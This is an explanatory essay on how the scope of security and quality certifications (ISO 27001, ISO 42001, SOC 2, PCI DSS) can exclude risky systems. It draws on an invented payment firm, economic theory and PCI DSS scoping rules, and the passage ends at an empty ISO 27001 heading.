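# Scope boundaries as a loophole in AI assurance and certification

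## What a certificate's scope is and who sets it

The scope of an assessment is the set of systems, sites, activities and dates that it covers. When an outside firm checks a company's security, quality or safety, its written confirmation of the result applies only to what was in scope. The certificate describes the scope in a sentence or short paragraph called the scope statement. The company being assessed usually proposes the scope.

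Leaving products out of a certificate's scope is often harmless. A factory that makes ten products may want a certificate only for the one its customers ask about. But a company could also leave out the systems most likely to go wrong, and a reader who sees only the logo would not know. AI developers have plenty of room to do this, because a single company may run a public chatbot, a cluster of machines that trains new models, and models that only its own staff use. A certificate for the chatbot is no evidence about the rest. Certification is far older than AI, and its conventions about scope come from factories, hospitals and payment firms.

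### The chain behind a certificate

A certificate is based on a standard, which is a published set of requirements. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes many of the best-known standards, including ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 27001 for information security. ISO does not certify anyone itself. Outside firms called assessors, or officially "certification bodies", examine a company against the standard and, if satisfied, issue the certificate. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that the assessor is competent and impartial. *Quality in the Supply Chain*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, includes a diagram showing a "line of sight" from the accreditation body through the assessor to the supplier and on to the customer, who reads the certificate.

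Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO adds that an assessor without it is not necessarily a bad one. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, an international association, sits above the national bodies. It has taken over the role of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose name is still on much of the guidance in use.

The company pays the assessor one fee for the application, another for the first certification, and more for maintaining the certificate. The assessor normally pays the accreditation body. The customer who relies on the certificate pays neither and has no contract with either. The rules treat this arrangement as a risk to manage. The *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) from PAB, the Philippine accreditation body, presents the international requirements for assessors of management systems as a list of questions. One is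 whether the assessor has evaluated its sources of income and can show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

### What different kinds of assurance can vouch for

In product certification, an assessor attests that a product meets stated requirements, so incomplete requirements weaken the attestation. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates this with a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element will not provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, even if the laboratory tests the cord honestly.

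Management system certification concerns how an organisation runs its processes. The assessor compares policies and procedures with the standard "according to a specific scope", as Carnahan and Phelps put it, and returns periodically to check whether the organisation follows them. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* told customers to expect an organisation that, "for the defined certification scope", consistently provides products that meet requirements. It also stated that the product itself was not certified. A general text for all management system standards replaced this document in 2019. For food safety, IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* says that a certificate does not mean a company will never have to recall its food.

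ISO 27001 and its AI counterpart, ISO 42001, are management system standards. A certificate to either is evidence that the company has a working process for finding and treating risks inside the scope. The assessor does not determine whether a particular server is secure or a particular model is safe.

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination produces a long attestation report, not a certificate. Accountants write these reports about firms that provide services to others, under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the report's parts: management's description of its system, management's written assertion that the controls meet the criteria, and the auditor's opinion on both. The examination generally covers the system or systems that deliver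 a service, not the whole firm. The report is meant for readers who already know how that system works and what could go wrong with it, so the accountants restrict who may use it.

The accountants also offer a broader examination, called SOC for Cybersecurity, which generally covers the security programme of a whole organisation and produces a report suitable for general readers. According to the US Department of Labor document, even this examination may cover only one business unit.

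### Four ways of leaving something out

The simplest kind of exclusion leaves out a system, a site or a department. NVISO, a security consultancy, writes that an organisation may limit an ISO 27001 certificate to certain departments, locations or legal entities. *Âmbito e aplicabilidade* (2020), the ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group's guidance for quality auditors, also treats such limits as normal. It accepts a hospital that certifies only its emergency department, a local government that certifies only some services, such as building permits, and a manufacturer that certifies one of several product lines. The scope statement has to make the limit clear. Readers can then infer what is excluded if they know what else the organisation does.

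A company can also keep a system inside the scope and drop a requirement. Under ISO 9001, that requirement has usually been design. UKAS's *Design in ISO 9001 Scopes* (2021) reports that organisations often claimed the design requirements did not apply because they designed no products, when in many instances they did design processes and services. UKAS told auditors to look harder at such claims. Under ISO 27001, a separate document called the Statement of Applicability lists the controls the company applies, those it leaves out, and the reasons. Customers generally have to ask to see it. SOC 2 allows a roughly similar choice, since a report may cover any of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. METR evaluates AI models, and its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), on one computing platform, covers only security.

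A service firm's management can exclude suppliers from an examination by choosing what accountants call the carve-out method. Many service firms run on rented cloud computers, so their customers depend on the host's controls as well as the firm's own. *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, from the American accounting firm Schneider Downs, explains that the inclusive method brings the supplier's services into the description and the examination, while the carve-out method removes them from both. Schellman, a firm that performs these examinations, presents carving out as the option to choose when the supplier may not cooperate fully with an audit.

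In the report on the software company Windsor Group AG (2026), the auditor explains that Windsor can keep its commitments only if suitable controls are also working at its cloud host, but then writes: "Our examination did not include the services provided by the subservice organization". Windsor's description gives the types of control the company assumed at the host, but does not disclose the actual ones. The report is open about this gap, and a large host could hardly submit to a fresh examination for every client. But the auditor's conclusion depends on the host's controls, and a customer who wants them checked has to obtain the host's own report and see whether it covers the controls Windsor assumed.

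The ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group gives the example of a shelving manufacturer that outsources its metal coating. The manufacturer must still include the coating in its quality system and show how it controls the work. An auditor who cannot visit the coating supplier judges the manufacturer's control over that supplier.

Time is the fourth way something can fall outside a certificate's scope. METR's report is Type 1, which means it describes the platform as of a single day, in this case 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report covers a period and includes tests of whether the controls worked throughout it. One Type 2 report from SAP (2025) is a SOC 1 report, a related format for controls that bear on clients' financial accounts. It covers April to September 2025, so someone reading it in December has no auditor's opinion on the months since. An ISO certificate, by contrast, applies to the years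 after it is issued. The normal cycle in the PAB checklist is three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a recertification audit in the third, and the company has to report major changes without delay. Between audits, the assessor knows about a new version of a system only if the company thinks the change is worth reporting.

### Who draws the line

Applicants settle much of a certificate's scope when they apply. In the PAB checklist, "the desired scope of the certification" is among the first things an applicant gives the assessor. The assessor reviews the application, may clear up misunderstandings, and then accepts it or declines it with reasons. Brand Compliance, a Dutch assessor, tells clients that they set the scope when they apply, that the auditor checks at the first stage whether the description is clear, and that the audit does not assess anything outside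 that scope. In a SOC 2 examination, the company's own management writes the system description.

On paper, the assessor must check the scope, not just approve it. The scope on a certificate must not be misleading or ambiguous, and the certified company must not imply that the certificate applies to activities or sites outside that scope. The ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group tells auditors to refuse misleading statements and gives examples: a firm that lists ten products but can show that it makes only three, a road builder that writes "general construction", and a scope that promises "the best product and the cheapest". European Accreditation's *Scopes of Certification* describes a case in which an accreditation official objected on similar grounds to a furniture remover's ISO 9001 certificate. The certificate named four British service standards, as if the assessor had certified the firm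 against those too.

These are all cases of claiming too much, and the list equips an auditor well to stop a company from stretching its certificate over work it does not do. The guidance has much less on a company that accurately claims a narrow scope and leaves its worst system outside it. One test is relevant. When an organisation certifies only part of itself, the auditor has to assess whether it has shown that whatever lies outside the quality system does not harm its ability to meet the standard and get the intended results. This test could be demanding or a formality, and the guidance does not specify how much evidence is enough. The ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group itself calls the guidance not definitive. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, and ISO 27001 have their own scope rules.

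### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield runs a payment service that takes card payments for online shops. It also runs a staff network for email, laptops and administrators' accounts, and a research cluster of powerful machines on which data scientists build models to spot fraud. Larkfield applies for ISO 27001 certification of the payment service only. The assessor finds the scope description clear, audits the service competently, and issues a certificate with this scope statement: "Information security related to developing, operating and supporting the Larkfield payment service."

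All of that is true. Larkfield's website then displays a badge reading "ISO 27001 certified". A shop owner choosing a payment provider sees the badge, perhaps asks for the certificate and files it, and concludes that Larkfield keeps card data safe. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes buyers behaving this way with SOC 2 reports. Once the vendor hands one over, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on".

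Whether the shop owner has made a mistake depends on facts that are not on the certificate, because an identical scope statement could cover either of two situations. In the first, the research cluster uses only made-up transactions and has no network connection to the payment service, and engineers manage the payment servers from dedicated machines inside the scope. A break-in at the cluster would embarrass Larkfield but would not harm the shop. In the second, data scientists work on copies of real card records, and engineers log in to the payment servers from ordinary office laptops. NVISO points out that buyers often overlook this last arrangement, in which a supplier may protect its servers well but neglect the workstations it manages them from. An intruder could then reach the shop's customers' data through either the cluster or the laptops, and the assessor has examined neither.

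### When a narrow scope is a loophole

A narrow scope can be sensible, so from here on "loophole" refers only to the exclusion of a material risk that readers still rely on the certificate to cover. A risk is material if it could cause the harm that readers want the certificate to guard against and is large enough that knowing about it would change what they do.

An exclusion is a loophole only if both halves of the definition hold. If the cluster has only invented data and no path to the payment service, the shop owner has misread the certificate but is not harmed. If the cluster is full of card records but Larkfield tells its customers plainly that nobody outside has checked it, the certificate is weak but honestly presented, and customers can ask for more protection or go elsewhere. Motive is not part of the definition. Larkfield may have started with the payment service because its customers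 asked about it first, meaning to add the rest later, and the ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group accepts that sort of gradual extension. The exclusion is still a loophole as long as the shops rely on the certificate for the card records in the cluster.

Buyers can find out only so much about what a certificate covers, so a misunderstanding is not always the reader's fault. NVISO advises them to compare the scope statement with what they are buying, go through the Statement of Applicability, and ask about suppliers. This is sound advice, and a large bank with a procurement department can follow it. On request, the assessor will normally confirm the company's name, the standard, the scope, the location and whether the certificate is still valid. Under the rules in the PAB checklist, nearly everything else the assessor learned about the client is confidential unless the client agrees in writing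 to release it. A shop owner who wants to know whether the research cluster holds real card records will therefore have to ask Larkfield.

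## Theory: why a firm leaves its riskiest systems out

Larkfield, the invented payment firm, may have an innocent reason for certifying its payment service and not its research cluster. Economic theory gives reason to expect less innocent exclusions too, even at a firm where nobody sets out to deceive. The arguments come from work on bank regulation, pay and salesmanship rather than certificates, so each applies to certification only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

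### Activity moves across the line

The economist Charles Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that effective rules penalise the firms they cover relative to those just outside, so business moves to unregulated firms. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a set of reform proposals from the banking crisis of that time, describes how this happens. An effective rule stops a bank from doing something it wanted to do, which usually lowers its return on capital. Customers and investors can then get better terms elsewhere. When the bank sees business leaving, it sets up a connected company outside the rule's scope to capture that business.

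Before 2007 many banks moved risk outside the regulatory boundary through conduits and structured investment vehicles, which were legally separate from the bank but still tied to its reputation. When the market turned, the risk returned to the parent bank. Something similar had happened in Britain in 1973. "Fringe banks" outside the official controls were doing much of the country's property lending, and when the property market collapsed, they collapsed too. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended the boundary to all banks.

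The argument holds only if the rule costs the firm something and the firm has a workable substitute outside the rule's scope. However, as a footnote in the appendix acknowledges, regulation sometimes raises profits, for instance by giving customers more confidence in the product. Certificates are supposed to do this, or firms would not volunteer for them. So the incentive to leave a system out should exist only where complying costs the firm more than it earns from the extra confidence.

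Certification also differs from bank regulation in that a company can propose its own scope. A bank cannot change the legal boundary, so it has to move business outside it. A company seeking certification can leave its systems where they are and exclude the awkward one, which is much cheaper than setting up a conduit. But a management system standard probably constrains a firm less than a capital requirement does, and a firm that finds compliance easy has little reason to exclude anything. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* argues that if firms are not trying to get around a rule, the rule may be ineffective. By that reasoning, if every company certified all its systems, the standard might be too weak to have much effect.

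### Effort moves to what someone measures

A firm can shift its attention between systems even if it moves none of them across the scope boundary. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer whose worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer can measure some tasks imperfectly and others not at all, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on the measured tasks. In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends on total effort, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

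Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best bonus for task 1 then depends on the quantity

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on task 2 itself. The more the tasks compete for the worker's time, the larger C₁₂ is and the smaller the bonus should be. It can fall to zero. In one of the paper's cases, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure punctuality but not care. The contractor will do some work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for finishing on time pulls all of that effort into speed, and a job done with no care at all is worthless, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

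With certificates, the buyers are in the employer's position and the company is in the worker's. The extra sales from the certificate are the bonus, and the assessor measures only what is in scope. If Larkfield's security staff spend the weeks before each audit tidying up the payment service, they are not patching the excluded research cluster. The model therefore predicts that the excluded system may end up less secure than if Larkfield had never sought a certificate.

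This does not follow for every firm, because the effect reverses when work on one task makes the other easier (in the formula, when C₁₂ is negative). A company that buys a better login system for its audited service may well use it for the whole office, since running two systems is more trouble than running one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can reduce the problem by giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable tasks to another. A research cluster with its own security team and budget loses less staff time and money to an audit of other systems. Whether exclusion leads to neglect therefore depends on whether the excluded and audited systems share staff, and on whether they share tools.

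### Silence as bad news

Buyers could stop companies from leaving out their riskiest systems by assuming the worst about anything excluded. According to a well-known result in economics, rational buyers will do this, and sellers will respond by revealing everything.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. Every seller with something in the box therefore does best to state the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who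 will never see the buyer again.

Also in 1981, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. By this logic, a shop owner who sees a certificate for only Larkfield's payment service should assume that the research cluster is in a terrible state. If the cluster is in decent shape, Larkfield should pay to have it certified too.

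The shop owner in the previous section did not do this, and the models' assumptions explain why. Grossman's buyer can see the size of the box, and Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know". The shop owner can do neither, because the certificate doesn't list what else Larkfield runs. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, fewer than the salesman has, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer is still sceptical and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported, but never learns what they are. A one-sentence scope statement is a tight limit of this kind.

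The results also assume that disclosure costs almost nothing, but including a system in an audit can be expensive. When it is, even a perfectly rational shop owner cannot tell why Larkfield left the cluster out. The cluster may have serious problems, or it may be fine and auditing it would have cost more than the reassurance was worth.

Some buyers do not notice the exclusion at all. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, show that if too few customers can understand a disclosure, the seller may not make it. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist with some customers who do not know that a harmful ingredient could exist. The more such customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because what it tells the informed customers also reaches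 the others and puts them off. The firm therefore discloses more when it can target the information narrowly. Certification is suited to this, since a company can show a bank's procurement team its Statement of Applicability on request while everyone else sees only the badge.

Competition does not necessarily make firms disclose deficiencies. In the model in *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies* (Schmitt and Bruckner, 2023), two rival firms can both stay silent when only some buyers know that a product might have a deficiency.

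Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found experimental support for this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A shop owner who picks a payment provider every few years gets hardly any feedback, but the result may matter less for large customers, whose professional buyers get more.

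### A model of what goes into scope

In a small model with invented numbers, any certificate is worth 5 to Larkfield, whatever its scope. Bringing a system into scope costs c, which covers the audit, the repairs needed to pass it, and the inconvenience to staff. If every buyer read the scope statement, including the system would bring in extra business worth v. Only a share r of buyers read it, so the extra business is worth r × v, and Larkfield includes the system only if r × v is at least c.

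| System | Cost c | Value v | r × v if all buyers read (r = 1) | r × v if 30% read (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | 1 | 4 | 4: included | 1.2: included |
| Staff network | 2 | 4 | 4: included | 1.2: left out |
| Research cluster | 10 | 8 | 8: left out | 2.4: left out |

Larkfield leaves out the staff network once fewer than half of buyers read the scope, even though checking it costs 2 and is worth 4 to fully informed buyers. The research cluster, the costliest system to check, stays out whether everyone reads the scope or 70% do not. If everyone reads it, leaving the cluster out is reasonable, because nobody relies on the certificate for it and the check would cost 10 but be worth only 8 to buyers. If 70% do not read it, many of them may assume the certificate covers the cluster, and the exclusion can become a loophole.

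The systems that cost the most to certify are not necessarily the riskiest. A system full of faults costs more to get through an audit, but so does one that is large or has poorly kept records. Buyers should also care more about a riskier system, which raises v. If c and v both rose in exact proportion to risk, risk would cancel out of the comparison, and Larkfield would certify everything or nothing depending on r. The riskiest systems drop out first only if cost rises faster with risk than value does. The numbers above assume this, since c goes up fivefold from the staff network to the cluster while v only doubles. The assumption seems plausible for a research system that changes every week, but it is an empirical claim that the model cannot establish.

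The example so far counts only the benefits to Larkfield and its customers. A break-in at the cluster would also hurt shoppers whose card details leak, and they are not Larkfield's customers. Suppose a check on the cluster would prevent harm to them worth 5. The check is then worth 13 in total and costs 10, so it ought to happen. Larkfield still leaves the cluster out, because nobody pays it for the extra 5. More careful buyers would not change this, because even at r = 1 the check would earn Larkfield at most 8. The problem is worse for an AI model that only its developer's own staff use. No customer buys access to it, so v may be close to zero however much harm it could do to outsiders, in which case the theory predicts exclusion at any r.

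This theory describes only incentives. How often firms actually leave out a dangerous system, and how much harm follows, depends on the real sizes of c, v and r and of the harm to outsiders. Estimating these requires evidence from firms that hold certificates.

### The case for narrow scopes

The same model also supports letting companies leave systems out. Suppose a rule required Larkfield to certify all three systems or none. With 30% of buyers reading the scope, full coverage brings in 5 for the badge plus 4.8 for the systems, and costs 13. Larkfield would lose 3.2, so it would give up the certificate, and then nobody outside would check the payment service either. Li and colleagues find a related effect, in which compulsory full disclosure can keep a firm out of the market and leave consumers worse off. A company's first certificate is also likely to be its hardest, because staff are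 still learning how to document and test controls. Starting with one service and adding others later may be the only route to a broad scope. The weakness of this argument is that nothing in the model makes the company continue after the first service, since it already has the 5 for the badge.

A narrow scope can also be correct because the excluded system is isolated. Checking the research cluster is of little use to the shops if the cluster really is cut off from their customers' data. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* similarly recommends that regulators supervise the institutions whose failure would disrupt a key market, let small funds fail, and put the boundary where little money is likely to flow across it. British regulators were relieved when foreign banks rather than British ones financed the Canary Wharf office development in London, because the foreign banks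 bore the risk. But the fringe banks had also seemed to be outside the Bank of England's responsibility until it felt it had to rescue them. For the same reason, a company's claim that a system is isolated needs checking.

Broad scopes also have a drawback, because the assessor may check each system less thoroughly. Twelve days on one service allow for real testing, while the same twelve days spread over six systems allow for a couple of interviews and a look at the paperwork on each. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies to the assessor here. Customers can count the systems named on a certificate but cannot see how carefully each was checked, so an assessor under pressure to cover more systems for the same fee will tend to test each one less.

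## What the PCI DSS and ISO 27001 rules say about scope, and what is disputed

In the model above, Larkfield freely chooses which systems to include. Real schemes restrict that choice to different degrees. As written, PCI DSS gives a company little discretion, because a system is in scope if card data passes through it or if a break-in there could endanger card data elsewhere. Under ISO 27001, the company sets the scope itself, but the certifier can object on some grounds.

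### From card data to a scope

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which the big card companies founded, writes PCI DSS but does not enforce it. The card companies, and the banks that handle merchants' card payments, decide who has to comply and how they prove it. Large firms usually use an outside assessor, while many small merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The current version is 4.0.1, published in PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024).

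A company first has to find every place where it stores, processes or transmits card data, and every route the data takes when a customer pays, gets a refund or disputes a charge. It also has to check backups and places where card data is not supposed to be. The long number on the card is the main data that brings a system into scope. A name or expiry date counts when it is kept with that number.

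The cardholder data environment consists of the systems, people and processes that handle card data. It also includes any system with unrestricted connectivity to one that handles card data, even if that system never touches the data itself. On a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, a single card database therefore brings the whole network into scope.

The scope also includes systems outside that environment from which someone could affect the security of card data, such as the servers that check passwords or distribute software updates, and the web server that sends a shopper to the payment page. PCI SSC's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) groups these as "connected-to and/or security-impacting" systems. The group includes machines that can reach the card systems only through another machine.

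Any remaining system can stay out of scope only if the company shows that card data would be safe even if an intruder took over that system. PCI SSC does not require segmentation, but without it the entire network is in scope. The 2017 guidance recommends assuming that everything is in scope until someone has verified otherwise. Putting office machines and card systems on separate parts of the network is not enough to exclude the office machines, because something also has to block traffic between them. A firewall that lets only a few chosen office machines reach the card systems makes those systems safer, but the chosen machines stay in scope.

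These rules settle most of the Larkfield example. If data scientists work on copies of real card records, the research cluster is part of the cardholder data environment, and Larkfield can't exclude it by writing a narrower scope statement. If engineers log in to the payment servers from office laptops, the laptops are in scope. PCI SSC's guidance includes a similar example, in which an administrator on the office network manages the card systems through a hardened intermediate machine with extra login checks. The administrator's workstation is fully in scope, but the rest of the office can stay out of scope if tests confirm that nothing else there can reach the card systems.

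Even with invented data and no connection, the cluster may still be in scope. The standard's list of in-scope components includes code repositories and tools that deploy software into the cardholder data environment. If Larkfield builds fraud models on the cluster and then installs them on the payment service, whatever transfers them is in scope. The cluster arguably is too, since someone who tampered with a model there could get malicious code onto the payment servers.

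### PCI SSC's warning about excluded systems

The 2017 guidance describes "a common pattern seen in data breaches", in which the attacker picks a system that the company has deemed out of scope, uses it to get into further systems, and eventually finds a path to card data. In an interview on PCI SSC's blog, its chief technology officer, Troy Leach, said that attackers often choose such systems because these have less oversight and fewer security controls. He added that many of the companies were trying to do the right thing and had overlooked "secondary or tertiary connections". A press release for the same guidance, PCI SSC's *Guidance Clarifies Scoping Principles Outlined in the PCI Data Security Standard* (2016), reports that breach investigators also kept finding companies that had not known the compromised systems held card data.

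This warning is weaker evidence than it looks, though it is about as close as a standards body comes to saying that the excluded systems are the dangerous ones. PCI SSC gives no numbers, and investigators see only breached companies, so nobody can tell from the warning how many exclusions are harmless. Also, under PCI SSC's own test, a system that offers an intruder a path to card data is in scope. The warning therefore mostly shows that companies apply the rule wrongly, not that the rule leaves dangerous systems out when applied correctly.

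There is at least one exception, which the guidance acknowledges its worked examples do not cover: an attacker could take over an administrator's account on the excluded network and use it to enter the card systems. Segmentation would not stop this because the stolen account can use a permitted connection. The guidance recommends restricting each account to the part of the network where its owner has a job to do.

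### Confirming the scope and testing the barriers

Companies have always had to validate their scope before an assessment. But according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, this was for a long time not something an assessor marked as "in place" or "not in place", and many companies neglected it. Version 4.0 made it a requirement like any other. The main duties in version 4.0.1 are these:

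| Requirement | Who has to do it | Duty | Minimum interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5.2 | Every assessed company | Confirm and document the scope | 12 months, and on significant change |
| 12.5.2.1 | Service providers | Same | 6 months, and on significant change |
| 12.5.3 | Service providers | Review how a major reorganisation affects scope | Each time |
| 11.4.5 | Companies that rely on segmentation | Try to break through it (penetration testing) | 12 months, and after any change to it |
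| 11.4.6 | Service providers that rely on segmentation | Same | 6 months, and after any change to it |
| A3.2.1 | Designated companies | Confirm and document the scope | 3 months, and on significant change |
| A3.2.4 | Designated companies that rely on segmentation | Penetration testing of it | 6 months, and after any change to it |
| A3.2.5 | Designated companies | Search for unencrypted card numbers, including outside the defined environment | 3 months, and on significant change |

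Larkfield handles payments for other firms, so it is a service provider and the six-month intervals apply. PCI SSC says the intervals are shorter because service providers tend to have more card data and change their networks more often. "Designated" companies are those a card company or bank has singled out for extra checks, for instance after a serious breach.

Under PCI DSS requirement 12.5.2, a company has to record what is in scope and its "justification for environments being out of scope", with a reason for each excluded environment. The reader of an ISO certificate, by contrast, has to guess what is missing. The assessor sees the PCI DSS record, but customers do not.

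The assessor must validate the scope separately and, where the company relies on segmentation, verify that it is adequate. But the company's own staff may carry out the penetration tests of that segmentation if they are qualified and organisationally independent, and the assessor's listed procedure for these tests (requirement 11.4.5) is to examine the methodology and results and interview people. PCI SSC tells assessors to question scoping decisions that the documents leave unclear, and to work "collaboratively" with the company on understanding them. According to the standard's notes on penetration testing, a test that finds nothing usually reflects shortcomings in the tester. But a segmentation test that finds nothing keeps systems out of scope, so the company has little reason to hire a better tester.

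The search for stray card data has a similar weakness. Every company has to identify all the locations of its card data, including any outside the environment it has defined, but most are only advised to use a search tool. Only designated companies have to run a proper search every three months and test the method every year. PCI SSC suggests testing it by planting dummy card numbers on various systems and checking whether the search finds them. That seems a good way to catch companies that do not know where their card data is, which is the mistake investigators kept reporting.

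### How far "connected to" reaches

Merchants spent years asking how far PCI DSS scope extends through connected systems. *Network Segmentation and PCI Compliance*, a guest post on the blog of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes their complaints about the lack of guidance. PCI SSC did not respond officially until December 2016.

Under PCI DSS, systems that connect to the cardholder data environment are in scope whatever they do and whatever the connection is for, even if it is limited to particular ports on particular machines. The argument is that someone has to check whether a connection is properly limited, and nobody will check if the system at the other end is out of scope from the start.

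The objection to this rule is that almost everything connects to something, so taken literally it would include shoppers' own computers and the internet. PCI SSC says that public networks are out of scope, and it ends the chain of connections at any system that cannot reach the card systems through an in-scope one. *Understanding "Connected-to"*, a practitioner's essay, proposes separating being in scope from having requirements to meet. If a shop's card terminal encrypts the card number immediately, the till connected to it may be in scope in principle even though no requirement applies to it. This is only one practitioner's reading, though PCI SSC also says that an in-scope system need not be subject to every requirement.

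The wording has changed over the years in ways that support a narrower reading. Version 3.2 applied to everything "included in or connected to" the cardholder data environment. A PCI SSC questionnaire for version 4.0 refers to companies that could affect the security of that environment, while the equivalent passage in version 4.0.1 refers to the security of the data itself. In 4.0.1, a connection makes a system part of the environment only if the connection is unrestricted. A company could argue that a machine with one tightly restricted connection, and no way of affecting card data, is now out of scope. But version 4.0.1 also tells companies, when they confirm their scope, to identify every system connected to the environment and make sure it is included. The text still supports the broad reading better, although the drafting could be clearer.

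Cloud computing makes the question harder. In a "zero trust" network, the system checks each request individually and does not trust a machine just because it is inside the network. The German security firm usd contributed to PCI SSC's 2024 supplement on modern networks. In the firm's *PCI SSC Special Interest Group Releases Guidance on Scoping and Segmentation*, a representative warns that companies often apply traditional scoping to such networks, which can leave security gaps.

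### Whether encrypted card data counts

Retailers have long wanted encrypted data out of scope. They argue that encrypted card numbers are useless to a thief without the key, so a shop that never holds the key shouldn't have to protect them as if they were readable. In December 2009 PCI SSC partly agreed. According to *PCI DSS Releases FAQ about End to End Encryption* (2010), a post on a retail payments blog, a new FAQ answer allowed encrypted data to be out of scope if the retailer could not decrypt it. The post called this "a huge win for retailers".

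PCI SSC's present position is stricter. Version 4.0.1 says encryption alone is "generally insufficient" to take card data out of scope, and PCI SSC's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope?* (2026) drops the word "generally". The standard notes that shop staff handle the physical cards and that there may be paper receipts. Any system that encrypts, decrypts or manages keys is in scope, and so is encrypted data in the same environment as its key. A shop that uses an encryption product from PCI SSC's approved list must still meet some requirements, though far fewer.

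The 2009 argument still applies to suppliers. PCI SSC's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope for third-party service* (2026) confirms that a backup company that stores encrypted card data may be able to leave that data out of its own scope if it has no access to the keys or the readable data. The company remains responsible for controlling access to the storage, and someone has to review those controls at least once a year.

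The retailers are right about the encrypted numbers themselves, but their argument fails if an intruder who can reach the numbers can also reach the key. Ruling that out requires examining how the shop manages its keys, so an exclusion based on encryption needs checking, just as one based on isolation does.

### The 2025 change for outsourced payment pages

Many online shops embed a payment form run by a specialist processor in their own web page. The card number goes from the shopper's browser to the processor without passing through the shop's servers. These shops can often use SAQ A, a self-assessment questionnaire for merchants that keep no electronic card data on their own systems. But the shop still controls the page around the form. An attacker who gets into the shop's website can add a script that covers the real form with a fake one and collects the card numbers shoppers enter.

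Version 4.0 of the standard added two requirements against this. Under 6.4.3, a merchant has to authorise the scripts on its payment page and keep a list of them. Under 11.6.1, it has to check, normally every week, for unauthorised changes to the page as the shopper's browser receives it. A slide in PCI SSC's *What is New for the PCI DSS v4.0 SAQs* (2023) gives "Many SAQ A merchant breaches" as a reason for putting such requirements into SAQ A.

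In January 2025, PCI SSC removed both requirements from SAQ A, about two months before they were due to become compulsory. PCI SSC's *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (2025) attributes the decision to "industry stakeholder feedback". To be eligible for SAQ A, a merchant must now instead confirm that its site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect its e-commerce systems.

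The new condition confused people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that merchants did not know how to confirm it for operations they had outsourced. *The Assessor's Guide to Understanding SAQ A Changes*, by Jscrambler, a company that sells protection against malicious scripts, calls the condition "much broader" than the requirements it replaced. Jscrambler's *Navigating SAQ A Changes* recounts an argument over whether "site" meant the whole website or only the payment pages. Jscrambler stands to gain from a strict rule, but the wording was clearly loose, and PCI SSC issued a clarification at the end of February. The condition concerns the merchant's webpage. Elliott's *FAQ 1588 Just Landed* (2025) explains that a merchant can meet it by using techniques like those in the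 two deleted requirements or by getting confirmation from its payment processor.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a florist with an online shop cannot realistically monitor scripts in browsers, and the processor can do it for thousands of shops at once. But the florist's website is still in scope, and the full standard still applies requirement 11.6.1 to pages with an embedded form, although merchants using SAQ A no longer have to report on it. PCI SSC replaced a specific weekly check with the merchant's own confirmation, for a group of merchants whose breaches had prompted the check. Whether that was a mistake depends on how good the processors' protections are and whether shops install the forms as instructed.

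### ISO 27001 and clause 4.3

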